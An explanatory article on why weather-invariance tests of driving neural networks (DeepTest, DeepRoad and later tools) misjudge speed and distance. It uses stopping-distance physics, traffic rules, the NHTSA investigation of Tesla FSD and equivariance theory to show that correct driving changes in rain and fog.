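# False invariance requirements in tests of automated driving

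## How driving models are tested by changing the weather in an image

Automated driving systems steer, brake and accelerate a car without continuous help from a person. Many of them rely on deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. In the simplest design, a single network called a driving model receives pictures from a front camera and returns a steering angle. Since 2017, researchers have tested driving models by adding rain, fog or snow to an image of a sunny road. They run the model on both versions and count an error if the outputs differ by more than a fixed amount. This test imposes an invariance requirement, meaning that the output should not change when the weather does. The objection is that good drivers adjust to bad weather, so for some outputs the requirement is wrong and correct driving is counted as an error.

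### The test oracle problem

Testing a program requires a test oracle, which is a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The usual oracle is a list of expected answers, but often no such list exists. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing, for a given input, correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. Even a small program can have this problem. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sine program that returns 0.4695 for 28 degrees. A tester cannot easily say whether that is right, because the precise value is common knowledge only for special angles such as 90 degrees.

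Correct output is harder to specify for road images. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built a testing tool called DeepTest, point out that a full specification of correct driving would have to recreate the logic of a human driver. Developers train driving models on data sets that pair each picture with the angle at which a human driver was steering at that moment. Nobody drove the same stretch at the same moment in fog, so a foggy version of the picture has no recorded angle of its own. The lack of an answer is a bigger problem for speed, because the right speed depends on how far the driver can see and how well the tyres grip.

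In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test a program without an oracle, which is a means of checking whether an output is correct. A tester who cannot check a single output can often check how two outputs relate. For example, adding 360 degrees to an angle does not change its sine, so the tester can run a sine program on 28 degrees and again on 388 degrees. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program contains a fault, although the tester does not know which result is wrong. If the results agree, the program may still be faulty, since one that returned 0.3 for every angle would also pass.

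A rule of this kind, called a metamorphic relation, states what should happen to a program's output when the tester changes the input in a given way. The 1998 report gives several examples, including one for a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. The path from a to b should be as long as the path from b to a, so the tester can check the program even when the network is too large to search by hand. The three researchers add that this check does not apply to a directed graph, which is like a town with one-way streets. The way back may be longer there, so a correct program could fail the test. Relations that hold for only some inputs have therefore been a problem for metamorphic testing from the beginning.

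For programs that compute sines or shortest paths, the tester can use mathematics to work out which inputs should give related outputs. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the normal procedure, in which the tester derives these relations from an algorithm that serves as the design specification, then uses them to check a program meant to implement it. No such written algorithm exists for driving, so the tester has to base the relation on a general idea of how a good driver behaves, which can be mistaken.

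### Input change, output comparison and tolerance

A metamorphic relation has two main parts, which *MarMot* (2023) calls the input relation and the output relation. The input relation defines how to make the second input from the first. In *MarMot*'s example, the first input is an image, called the source image, and the second is a slightly brighter copy, called the follow-up image. The output relation defines how the two results should compare. In this example, they should be almost the same.

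A test can check for relations between outputs other than sameness. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, which should return at least as many results for one keyword as for that keyword combined with a second. A relation that requires the output to stay the same is an invariance relation, and the early weather tests for driving models all used this type.

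Because a steering angle is a number on a continuous scale, an invariance relation also needs a tolerance, the largest difference that the tester will accept. For a model f, a source image x, a follow-up image x′ and a tolerance ε, the relation reads

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 10 degrees, a model passes if it steers 3 degrees left on the sunny image and 8 degrees left on the rainy one, but fails if it goes from 3 degrees left to 15 degrees right. Tian and colleagues describe the choice of tolerance as a trade-off, since a tight tolerance produces many false alarms and a loose one misses real faults.

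### A relation for every image and every kind of weather

The most explicit statement of the weather relation comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*. In their notation *I* is a stream of road images, *T* is a set of image transformations such as the addition of snow, and DNN(i) is the steering angle that the network returns for image i:

∀ i ∈ *I* ∧ ∀ τ ∈ *T*: DNN(τ(i)) = DNN(i)

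The statement is that, for every image and every transformation in *T*, the model's output is the same on the altered image as on the original. The objection is to applying this to every image and every transformation. The images include both an empty straight road and a blind bend beside a school, and the transformations include every kind of weather in *T*, whether a thin drizzle or a snowstorm. The statement is false if a correct driver would respond differently to even one transformation of one scene.

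Zhang and colleagues introduce *T* as a set of transformations that change the road scene without affecting the prediction. If this is a definition, the relation is true by construction, because any transformation that ought to change the output is not in *T*. Their substantive claim is that heavy snow and hard rain belong in *T*, which they support by remarking that the predicted direction should be approximately the same on fine and rainy days. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) presents this as an assumption. It is reasonable for direction, because a road curves the same way in sunshine and in rain. However, the relation as written does not mention direction, and the accompanying text says that "driving behaviors" should be consistent whatever the weather.

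### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

The first of these tools was DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues used to alter images in nine ways: changing the brightness or contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating, blurring, and adding fog or rain with Adobe Photoshop filters. They tested three networks on the altered images. These were Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition held by the education company Udacity. DeepTest also searched for combinations of alterations that activated as many of a network's neurons as possible, to try to trigger unusual behaviour.

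Their starting point was strict equality between the angle on the source image and the angle on the follow-up image. They gave it up because there is usually no single correct steering angle for an image, and a car can safely tolerate small variations. In its place they put the condition

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θₜ is the network's steering angle on the altered image, and θ̂ is the human driver's angle on the original. MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, measured against the driver's angles, and the multiplier λ sets the tolerance. The formula now compares the network's output with the driver's instead of comparing two outputs of the network. It still relies on invariance, because using θ̂ for the altered image assumes that the driver would have steered the same way in fog as in sunshine.

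With the tolerance λ set to 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 erroneous behaviours: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 under the guided combinations and 330 under the simpler alterations. One network, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the fog cases. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces the count for rain from 6,133 to 63 and the count for fog from 9,018 to 2,801. The researchers also checked the reported cases by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms in which the steering was safe, including 34 in fog and 23 in rain. They call this check subjective and approximate. It covered only steering, so it could not have revealed false alarms about speed.

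Tian and colleagues knew that an alteration can change the correct answer. They write that after a 30-degree rotation, the correct steering angle can vary widely with the image's contents, so a violation need not be a fault. They therefore filtered the simple alterations, keeping only those that left the network's average error close to its error on the original images. They did not filter rain and fog, reasoning that images with these effects should produce the same outputs as the originals. They then retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy images, and its mean squared error on the rest fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

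Zhang and colleagues thought DeepTest's images were unrealistic. Its rain was lines drawn over the image, without the blur of a wet lens, and its fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph. They generated their weather with a neural network that translates images from one style to another, trained on sunny Udacity footage and frames from two YouTube videos, one of heavy snow and one of hard rain. They then altered two episodes of highway driving and fed the original and altered versions to three models from the Udacity community, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman. They counted an image as inconsistent if the steering angles predicted for its two versions differed by more than an error bound, and they tried four bounds.

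| Weather added | Model | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Many of these cases look like real failures. No competent driver on a highway responds to snow by turning 40 degrees away from the line he would otherwise take, but Autumn did so on more than ten thousand images. The generated images may be partly responsible, since the image generator can remove trees or cars, as the researchers concede. Still, an invariance relation for steering can find gross faults, which is consistent with the objection.

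Like Tian and colleagues, the DeepRoad team considered strict equality of steering angles "too strong to be practical", because a slightly different angle may still be safe. Both groups allowed for harmless variation around a correct angle that they assumed was fixed, and neither considered that rain or fog might change it.

The models in DeepTest controlled only steering, though Tian and colleagues expected that their techniques "should be readily applicable" to braking and acceleration in models that controlled them. When Zhang and colleagues presented DeepRoad at a conference in September 2018, they noted that they had tested steering but not speed adjustments. The conference version also contains a second module, for use on the road, which compares each incoming image with the training images and refuses to make a prediction if they differ too much. At one setting, it rejected all of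 the real rainy images in a trial, 85 percent of the snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones. The researchers wanted the system to be able to advise the driver to take over in such cases, which means they intended the weather to change its output.

### The objection

Rain, fog, darkness or a parked van that hides part of the road can change what a correct driver does. A relation that requires the same output for every image and every such alteration is therefore a false relation, meaning one that a correct system would violate. Slowing down in fog is a correct adaptation, a change in output that the conditions call for, but the test records it as a fault. A wider tolerance does not fix this, because the correct output has changed.

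How far the objection applies depends on which of three kinds of output is tested. The first is what the system sees. *TigAug* (2025), a tool for testing traffic light detection, requires the detected lights to stay the same whatever weather the tester adds to the image. This is reasonable for rain, which doesn't change a light's color, but not for fog thick enough to hide the light from any camera.

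Tests can also check what the car does, including its steering, speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. These need not change together. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation that requires the car to slow down when day changes to night, and others that require its steering to stay the same when, for instance, the tester adds more road users to a scene with an obstacle.

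Finally, a model may detect the same pedestrian in clear air and in mist but assign a lower probability to the detection in mist, as a careful human observer would. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds an uncertainty threshold to its metamorphic relations but still requires the output after snow is added to match the original within an error margin.

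## Why correct speed and distance depend on weather, light and hidden areas

The objection depends on good driving changing with the weather or the view, and simple mechanics supports this premise. A driver who comes upon a stationary obstacle needs enough road to notice it, react and brake to a halt. The sight distance is the length of road ahead that the driver or the sensors can see is clear. If the car needs more road than this to stop, it can hit an obstacle that comes into view too late to avoid.

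### The highest speed at which a car can stop in time

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v and the driver takes a time t to react. The car covers a distance vt before the brakes act. After that, the grip of the tyres limits how hard the car can brake. On a level road the largest braking force is μmg, where m is the mass of the car, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that is higher on a dry road than on a wet one. The car stops when this force has used up its kinetic energy of ½mv², which takes a distance of v²/(2μg). The mass cancels out. The whole stopping distance is therefore

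s = vt + v²/(2μg)

If s is the sight distance, solving for v gives the stopping speed, the highest speed at which the car can still stop within the road its driver can see:

v = μg(√(t² + 2s/(μg)) − t)

With a reaction time of 1 second and a sight distance of 60 m, the highest speed from which a car can stop within the distance it can see is about 82 km/h on a dry road (friction coefficient 0.7) and 65 km/h on a wet one (0.4). If fog cuts the sight distance on the wet road to 30 m, that speed falls to 43 km/h.

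A driver who stayed at 82 km/h on the wet road would need 88 m to stop, and would still be doing about 53 km/h on reaching an obstacle 60 m away. In the fog, the car would travel 23 of the 30 visible metres before the driver touched the brake, and it would hit the obstacle at about 77 km/h. Yet under a relation that requires the same speed on the clear image and the foggy one, 82 km/h on both is a pass.

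The exact figures depend on the assumptions, so the formula gives the direction of the change with much more certainty than the amount. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the three speeds become 73, 60 and 38 km/h. Friction also varies with the tyres, the road surface and the depth of the water. On ice, where μ can be as low as 0.1, a driver with 60 m of sight and a reaction time of 1 second has a stopping speed of 36 km/h.

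### Grip and sight

The speed falls from 82 to 43 km/h because rain makes the road slippery, which lowers μ, and fog hides the road, which lowers s. To separate the two effects, the formula can be applied to a case the example omits, a dry road with 30 m of sight.

| Road surface | 60 m of sight | 30 m of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (μ = 0.7) | 82 km/h | 52 km/h |
| Wet (μ = 0.4) | 65 km/h | 43 km/h |

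In this example, halving the sight distance lowers the correct speed more than a wet road does. The speed still falls by less than half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

Weather often affects both sight distance and grip. Heavy rain wets the road and fills the air with spray. Falling snow also obscures the view and makes the road even more slippery. After rain stops, the road stays wet even once the view has cleared. A tester who adds falling rain to a picture but leaves the road looking dry has reduced the sight distance but given the driving model little evidence of reduced grip.

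Darkness affects the correct speed only by limiting the driver's sight to what the headlights and street lamps show. It does not make the road more slippery. If the headlights reveal a pedestrian in dark clothing only 30 m ahead, the stopping speed on a dry road is 52 km/h, the same as in fog with 30 m visibility. On a well-lit street, the sight distance may hardly change.

Obstructions, which researchers call occlusions, also affect only what the car can see. A hedge on the inside of a bend or a lorry at a junction can hide the road even on a bright, dry day. The correct speed depends on the distance to the nearest place from which something could enter the car's path unseen, which may be much shorter than the distance to the horizon.

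### A parked van

A van parked at the side of a street can hide a pedestrian in front of it. The road past the van looks clear, but someone could step out at any moment.

A careful driver slows down when passing a van that blocks the view. On a dry road with a reaction time of 1 second, a car needs 28 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 13 m from 30 km/h. The driver also moves out to leave more room. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses a 1 m gap between the van and the car's path in about 0.7 seconds, which is less than the driver's reaction time. Crossing a 2 m gap takes 1.3 seconds. Moving out also lets the driver or camera see more of the space in front of the van.

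Slowing down and moving out each make a collision less likely, and the lower speed makes any collision less severe. A collision is still possible, because the pedestrian may step out when the car is only a few metres away. If oncoming traffic leaves no space to move out, the car has to rely on slowing down alone.

Moving out around a parked van requires steering, so the van is a harder case than rain or fog, where it is reasonable to assume that the correct direction stays the same. If a tester adds a parked van to an image of an empty street and requires the same steering angle, a careful model can fail the test by moving out, even though the van is not directly in its path.

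### Traffic rules

Several countries have written these adjustments into law or official guidance. Section 3 of the German road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather. The maximum is 50 km/h when fog, snowfall or rain reduces visibility to less than 50 m, and drivers must go slower if conditions require it. Drivers must also be able to stop within the distance they can see, and the stopping formula is based on this condition. On a narrow road where they might endanger oncoming vehicles, they must be able to stop within half that distance.

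The speed limit and the general duty to adapt speed to conditions can require different speeds. With a reaction time of 1 second on a wet road, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 38 m to stop. A driver who can see 45 m ahead can therefore drive at the 50 km/h limit, but a driver who can see only 30 m ahead has to slow to 43 km/h. A test that checked only the limit would miss a car driving too fast at 50 km/h with 30 m of visibility.

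Section 18 of the same German regulations also makes an exception for darkness. A driver using dipped headlights on a motorway need not be able to stop within the range of the beam if the tail lights of the vehicle ahead are clearly visible and the gap to it is sufficient. The vehicle ahead is evidence that the road beyond the beam is clear. Changing a picture of such a scene from day to night may therefore leave the correct speed unchanged.

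In France, Article R413-2 of the highway code (*Code de la route*) lowers the speed limit in rain or other precipitation from 130 to 110 km/h on motorways, and from 110 to 100 km/h on other roads with a central reservation. Article R413-4 lowers the limit to 50 km/h on all roads when visibility is below 50 m. A car travelling at 130 km/h on a dry French motorway therefore has to slow down when it rains, however good its tyres and sensors are, while a car already travelling at 100 km/h can comply with the rain limit without changing its speed.

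Rule 126 of Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to drive at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. On fast roads it recommends a gap of at least two seconds to the vehicle in front, at least twice that on wet roads and up to ten times as much on icy ones. At 65 km/h, two seconds is 36 m and four seconds is 72 m. A model that kept the same gap in the dry and wet versions of a scene would satisfy an invariance relation for distance, but it would follow the Highway Code in both only if that gap was long enough for the wet road. Rule 125 advises drivers to reduce speed at night because other road users are harder to see. Rule 206 advises them to pass parked vehicles slowly and carefully, especially ice cream vans, because children may run into the road.

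The rules above concern human drivers, but UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions under which countries that use it approve automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant supervision. The system must adapt its speed to the infrastructure and the environment, for example in tight curves and bad weather. The manufacturer must also provide ways to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the range of the sensors. For example, the system can slow down when visibility is too low, prevent activation, or hand control back to the driver. A manufacturer whose system kept the same speed in all weather would have to show that this speed was slow enough for the worst conditions in which the system could operate. One proposed repair is to turn such rules into tests that require a lower speed or a longer gap.

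### How much human drivers slow down

Measurements on real roads show that drivers slow down in bad weather, though often by less than the formula would suggest. Ibrahim and Hall (1994), in *Effect of Adverse Weather Conditions on Speed-Flow-Occupancy Relationships*, used motorway detectors in Ontario, Canada, to compare traffic on clear, rainy and snowy days. Free-flow speed, which is the speed drivers choose when other traffic does not hold them up, fell by about 2 km/h in light rain, 3 km/h in light snow and 5 to 10 km/h in heavy rain. In heavy snow it fell by 38 to 50 km/h.

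With a speed relation that has a tolerance of 5 km/h, these drivers would pass in light rain, but nearly all of them would fail in heavy snow. The labels "rain" and "snow" are a poor basis for deciding whether an output should change, because light snow had much less effect than heavy rain.

*Effect of Weather on Free-Flow Speed* (Kyte, Khatib and colleagues, 2001) combines traffic counts from a rural interstate highway in Idaho with readings from roadside weather and visibility sensors, and fits an equation to the speeds. In this equation, a wet road lowers the average speed by 9.5 km/h and a snow-covered one by 16.4 km/h. Visibility has no effect above 280 m. Below that, every 10 m of lost visibility lowers the speed by about 0.8 km/h.

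For a wet road with 100 m of visibility, this equation gives an average speed of about 98 km/h, compared with about 122 km/h on a dry road in clear air. The stopping formula, with the same reaction time and friction as before, gives a maximum of 88 km/h. The average driver therefore slowed by more than 20 km/h but was still going too fast to stop within the visible 100 m.

Both studies were observational, so some of the difference may come from who was on the road, since nervous drivers can stay home in a snowstorm. Both also come from fast North American highways, where stationary obstacles are rare and drivers may accept risks they would avoid on a village street. The results agree with the formula about the direction of the speed change, but they are weaker evidence about the correct amount, because many of the drivers in the averages may have been driving badly.

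### The American investigation of Tesla

A current case in the United States concerns a driver assistance system that may have failed to respond when its view got worse. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road, and it relies entirely on cameras. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after four crashes. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the suspected defect as a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions".

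On 18 March 2026 the regulator closed this evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's closing document of the same title (2026) narrows the suspected defect to a failure of the part of the software that should detect when the cameras can no longer see properly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or dust in the air, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

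Tesla began working on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA estimated that the new stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more recent incidents for analysis. It also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

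In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the quantities needed to calculate a stopping speed. Tesla must state the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which corresponds to s in the formula. It must also state how long the system takes to recognize an obscured area after it first appears, and how long after that it takes to issue a warning. These delays add to the driver's reaction time. If a driver needed 3 seconds instead of 1 to respond and the system did not brake by itself, the stopping speed on a dry road with 60 m of sight would fall from 82 to 53 km/h. NHTSA also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers before it hands over control.

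The investigation was still open in the latest reports. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the questions, and NHTSA moved their deadline from 12 August to 23 September 2026, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the engineering analysis as continuing.

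NHTSA is treating the absence of a response to poor visibility as a possible safety defect, but it has not concluded that FSD is defective, and nine crashes are weak evidence of how often the system fails. The current allegation concerns detection and warning, so it is not direct evidence that the cars were going too fast. Tesla appears to accept that speed should depend on the weather. Its November 2026 release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list improved speed handling in "inclement weather" but do not specify how much the car slows.

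### When the correct speed stays the same

Some changes in an image require no change in driving. Light cloud darkens the image and softens its shadows, but the road stays just as dry and is visible just as far ahead. Since μ and s don't change, the car has no reason to slow down. An invariance relation for speed is correct here, and a model that brakes in response to light cloud is faulty.

Even real rain or fog may require no change, because the stopping speed is only an upper limit. The driver also has to obey the speed limit, take bends slowly enough and keep behind other traffic, and the lowest of these limits applies. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h and 60 m of sight, rain lowers the stopping speed from 82 to 65 km/h, so a driver already doing 50 can continue at 50. If fog then reduces the sight distance to 30 m, the stopping speed falls to 43 km/h and the driver has to slow down.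 Even then, a car driving through a car park at 10 km/h or waiting at a red light would not have to slow down. One of the proposed repairs therefore uses the stopping speed to decide when a test applies.

The car's equipment can also offset some of the effects of rain and darkness. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA limits reduced visibility to circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. That limit is sensible for an investigation of what cameras can see, but it does not settle the correct speed, because wipers restore the view without drying the road. With 60 m of sight through a clean windscreen, the stopping speed on the wet road is still 65 km/h.

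## What a false invariance relation costs

An invariance relation is a claim about correct driving, so it can be wrong before anyone runs a model. Let f*(x) be the correct output for an image x, and let τ(x) be the same scene after a change of conditions τ, such as rain. With a tolerance ε, sameness is a valid requirement for that scene and that change only if

|f*(τ(x)) − f*(x)| ≤ ε

An invariance relation is false when the correct speeds under the two conditions differ by more than its tolerance. For example, if the correct speed falls from 82 km/h on a dry road to 65 km/h on a wet one, a relation with a tolerance of 5 km/h is false.

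The inequality applies to one scene and one change at a time. On a wet road with 60 m of sight, a mist that hides the last 5 m lowers the stopping speed by about 3 km/h, so an invariance relation with a tolerance of 5 km/h holds. A fog that hides 30 m lowers it by 22 km/h, so the same relation is false.

The definition treats the correct speed as a single number, but the stopping speed is only an upper limit. A car that drove at 43 km/h in sunshine, rain and fog would be safe in all the examples so far and would pass every invariance test. But on a clear day, where 82 km/h is safe, it would take 14 minutes instead of 7 to drive 10 km.

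### Four possible verdicts

A test can go right or wrong in four ways, depending on whether the speed should change and whether it does.

| | The model keeps its speed | The model changes its speed |
|---|---|---|
| The speed should stay the same (light cloud) | Pass, correctly | Fail, correctly |
| The speed should fall (rain on a fast road) | Pass, although the model is at fault | Fail, although the model may be right |

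In the bottom row, a car that slows from 82 to 65 km/h in the rain fails, and a car that ignores the rain passes. A car that speeds up in the rain correctly fails, but the test doesn't distinguish it from the car that slows down. Suppose a tester runs two models on 100 scenes of this kind. One slows correctly every time and has 100 violations, while the other never slows and has none. Ranking the models by violations would then favor the dangerous one.

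*Safe2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenarios, includes one in which SimLingo, a camera-only driving model, approached a child at high speed without slowing down. The child became visible 0.65 seconds before the impact, and the car was still doing 35.9 km/h when it hit. An invariance relation for speed would have counted this approach as a pass if SimLingo had driven at the same speed with a clear view.

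Researchers still disagree about whether it is a good sign when a driving model's output changes in fog. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests driving models that write out the reasons for their actions. It adds fog to the camera images and counts how often the stated reasons change. Its subtitle calls these changes "reasoning fragility". The reasons changed more often in heavy fog than in light fog. Some of these changes may well be errors, but the count would also rise if a model began to give fog as a reason for slowing down.

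Unlike an invariance test, *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the model is not using the picture. The researchers tested six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 24 clear scenes and on versions of each with added fog, rain and snow. They asked questions about driving, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, and measured how often each model's answer changed with the weather. They found that the models responded too little. If read alone, this measure can count a correct answer as a failure, because some answers should not change with the weather, such as whether a junction has a traffic light.

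### Why a wider tolerance does not help

A tester who sees careful cars failing may widen the tolerance. With a tolerance of 17 km/h, a car that correctly slows from 82 to 65 km/h passes, but so does a car that stays at 82 km/h or one that speeds up to 99 km/h, from which it would need 124 m to stop on the wet road. Accepting the correct drop to 43 km/h in fog requires a tolerance of 39 km/h, which lets any speed from 43 to 121 km/h pass.

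The problem is the form of the relation. A model that ignores the weather produces two identical outputs, so their difference is zero and the model passes at any tolerance ε. Widening the tolerance removes false alarms but does not help detect cars that fail to slow down when they should.

A tolerance of 39 km/h also weakens the test where the speed should stay the same. A model could brake from 82 to 43 km/h because of a light cloud and still pass. A separate tolerance for each kind of weather would prevent this, but a model that ignores fog would still pass.

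### Rain images with fair-weather labels

Developers also use altered images to train driving models (data augmentation), which provides more varied examples without more driving. Each new image needs a label, the output the model should learn to produce, and the easiest choice is to copy the original image's label. This is reasonable if the label is the position of a lane marking. But if the label is a speed, copying it trains the model to output 82 km/h on the wet road too.

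Many recent models predict a trajectory, a list of the car's positions at fixed times over the next few seconds. A trajectory contains the speed as well as the direction, because a slower car travels a shorter distance between those times. Copying a fair-weather trajectory onto a rain image therefore copies the speed.

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study supported by the robotaxi company Waymo, explicitly assumes that the expected driving behaviour depends largely on the layout of the scene and is "mostly independent" of weather and lighting. The researchers generated videos of the same traffic in different conditions, gave them to a driving model, and measured the average distance between the positions it predicted and those in the original recording. Over five seconds, this error was 0.858 m without rain and 0.874 m with it. They attribute the small increase to added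 uncertainty.

A model that slowed down for the rain would score badly by this measure. If it followed the recorded path exactly but braked gently, at 1 m/s², after five seconds it would be 18 km/h slower than the recorded car and 12.5 m behind it. Its average error would be about 4.2 m, nearly five times the error reported for rain. The actual increase in error was less than 2 cm, which suggests that the model hardly slowed down on average, although many of the scenes may not have required it to.

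The same study tests whether generated videos are realistic by comparing the trajectories that the model plans from a real video with those it plans from the generated one, and counting the scenes in which the two sets do not differ significantly. The share was 69.6 percent when the conditions matched the recording and 69.3 percent when the researchers added rain. If the model had slowed down in the rain, the share would have fallen and the video would have seemed less realistic. The researchers acknowledge that they assume the correct trajectories are the same in all conditions and do not assess the consequences for road safety.

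Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, rely on the same assumption for training. Their method adapts a driving model to particular stretches of road, such as construction zones. To prepare the model for other weather and lighting, they edited recorded frames with an image generator and kept the original trajectories. They argue that the trajectories remain valid because the generator preserves the scene's geometry, the lanes and the positions of other road users. This is a good argument for keeping the path but not the speed, since a wet road can require a lower speed even when the geometry is the same.

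On difficult test frames edited to show rain or dusk, the augmentation lowered the average error over four seconds from 1.88 m to 1.29 m. These frames also had fair-weather trajectories, so the result shows that the model came closer to fair-weather driving. That is an improvement if the model had been steering into a construction zone, but it is not evidence that the speed was right, because gentle braking at 1 m/s² would by itself produce an average error of about 2.7 m.

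Weather augmentation can use correct labels. *Drive&Gen* trained its model on generated videos that kept the weather of each original recording, so a rainy video came with a trajectory that someone had driven in the rain. The model's error on real rainy drives was 0.838 m, compared with 0.848 m after further training on real videos alone. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, instead uses clips with altered weather to train a driving model, and it also measures trajectory error. A lower trajectory error in such experiments can reflect better steering, a speed closer to the recorded driver's, or both.

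### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Research on symmetry in neural networks offers a way to estimate the harm from a false invariance relation. A function is equivariant if a change to its input produces a matching change in its output. For example, rotating a picture of an arrow by 90 degrees should also rotate the direction that a program reports for the arrow by 90 degrees. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. Developers can build either property into a network so that it holds for every input, whatever the training data contain.

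*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways in which a built-in property can relate to the true answers. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the definitions so that they apply to each input separately. Its example is a network that reads digits and gives the same answer when the picture is turned upside down. This equivariance is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 upside down, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 would never appear in the data.

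The requirement that speed stay the same is correct for light cloud and incorrect for rain that calls for a lower speed. It is extrinsic when the altered image shows something the car will never encounter, such as a snowstorm in a city where the car operates only in summer, or artificial rain unlike anything a real camera would record.

The 2022 study also tested data augmentation. The researchers trained an ordinary network to estimate how far three coloured toy ducks had turned between two pictures, and added rotated copies of the training pictures with the same labels. When the copies were extrinsic, for example because the camera viewed the ducks at an angle, augmentation made the network more accurate. In another version of the task, the correct answer changed sign if the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating the pictures could swap the ducks' positions, so some of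 the copied labels were wrong, and augmentation made the network less accurate.

Extrinsic changes can be harmful. In a robot experiment from the 2023 study, a network with a built-in mirror symmetry had to push one object left and another right. It could tell the two sides apart only by their shade of grey. It succeeded in 71.5 percent of trials, compared with 99.5 percent for an ordinary network.

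### The smallest error an invariant model can make

The 2023 study proves a lower bound on the error of an invariant model that predicts a number. In the researchers' notation, G is the set of changes that the model ignores, and Gx is an orbit, the set of all versions of one input x that these changes can produce. For an invariant model h and a true function f, the average squared error satisfies

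err(h) ≥ ∫_F p(Gx) V_Gx[f] dx

Here p(Gx) is the probability of meeting some version of the input, and V_Gx[f] is the variance of the correct answers over those versions. F contains one representative of each orbit, so the integral covers every orbit once. The result follows because an invariant model must give the same answer c for all versions of an input. The average squared error is smallest when c is the mean of the correct answers, weighted by how often each version occurs, and that smallest error is the variance.

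Suppose a scene has only two versions, and the correct speed is 82 km/h on the dry road and 65 km/h on the wet one. If the two versions are equally common, the best single speed for both is 73.5 km/h, which is 8.5 km/h too slow on the dry road and 8.5 km/h too fast on the wet one. If only 10 percent of cases are wet, the best single speed is 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 65 = 80.3 km/h, which is 15.3 km/h too fast on the wet road.

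| Share of cases with rain | Best single speed | Error on the dry road | Error in rain | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.5 km/h | 8.5 km/h | 8.5 km/h | 8.5 km/h |
| 10% | 80.3 km/h | 1.7 km/h | 15.3 km/h | 5.1 km/h |
| 1% | 81.8 km/h | 0.2 km/h | 16.8 km/h | 1.7 km/h |

As rain becomes rarer, the average error shrinks but the error in rain grows. A developer who looked only at the average would prefer the model in the bottom row, although it drives fastest on the wet road.

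An experiment with printed digits from the same study shows the same concentration of errors. A network that ignored quarter turns and reflections classified 92.5 percent of the digits correctly, against 96.6 percent for an ordinary network. Accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent on 6 and from 96.1 to 76.2 percent on 9, but hardly changed on the other eight digits.

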